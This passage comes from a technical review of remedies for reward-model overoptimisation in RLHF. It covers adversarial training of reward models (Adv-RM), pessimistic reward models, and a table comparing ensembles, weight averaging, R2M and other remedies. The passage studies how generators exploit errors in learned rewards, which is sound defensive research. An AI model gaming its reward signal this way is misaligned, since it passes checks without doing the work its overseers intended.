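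Adv-RM uses a second reward model to identify bad text, so it misses any error that the two reward models share. It can also add a good but unusual response to the training data as a rejected one if the second model underrates it. Adding many more than 1,000 of Adv-RM's comparisons made the generator worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the attacks being too similar to one another.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that generators trained against such hardened reward models also drift less. Stronger adversarial training of the reward model tended to result in a lower KL divergence per token for the generator. A language model judge preferred one such generator's responses to the untrained model's by 57.7% to 37.3%, which suggests that this generator did not drift less simply because it learned less.

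Running the attack and the defence at the same time is harder because the generator then trains on a reward that keeps changing. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) identifies this instability as the main challenge for adversarial training and avoids it by using rejection sampling, which selects among finished responses. Adv-RM instead finishes each attack before retraining the reward model.

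### How the remedies compare

Most of the evidence comes from generators with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and often from gold reward models instead of people.

| Remedy | Tie restored | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New comparisons | Data, to the current generator | Gold scores stay positive above 200 nats | Cost of labels; gains shrink after three rounds |
| Old comparisons with new weights | Data, to the current generator | Win rate up from 59.6% to 68.6%, mostly from moving the KL reference | Can't supply judgements of text that nobody compared |
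| Filtered comparisons | Data, to whatever the filter selects | A random subset did worse than the full pool | Discards useful comparisons |
| R2M | Hidden states of the current generator | Chat win rate up from 28.4% to 34.5% | Learns from its own scores, including its errors |
| Keeping the output layer | Shared features of the base model | Accuracy on one unfamiliar test up from 73.4% to 79.8% | Score still ignores how probable the text is |
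| Ensembles | None; separate pretraining loosens the tie through weights | Win rate up from 85.3% to 90% with separate pretraining | Members share errors, such as overrating lists |
| Weight averaging | None | Little different from an ensemble over repeated rounds | Needs reward models with the same starting weights |
| Adversarial training | Data, to the reference model | Two to three times as many useful training steps | Three times the computation; misses shared errors |
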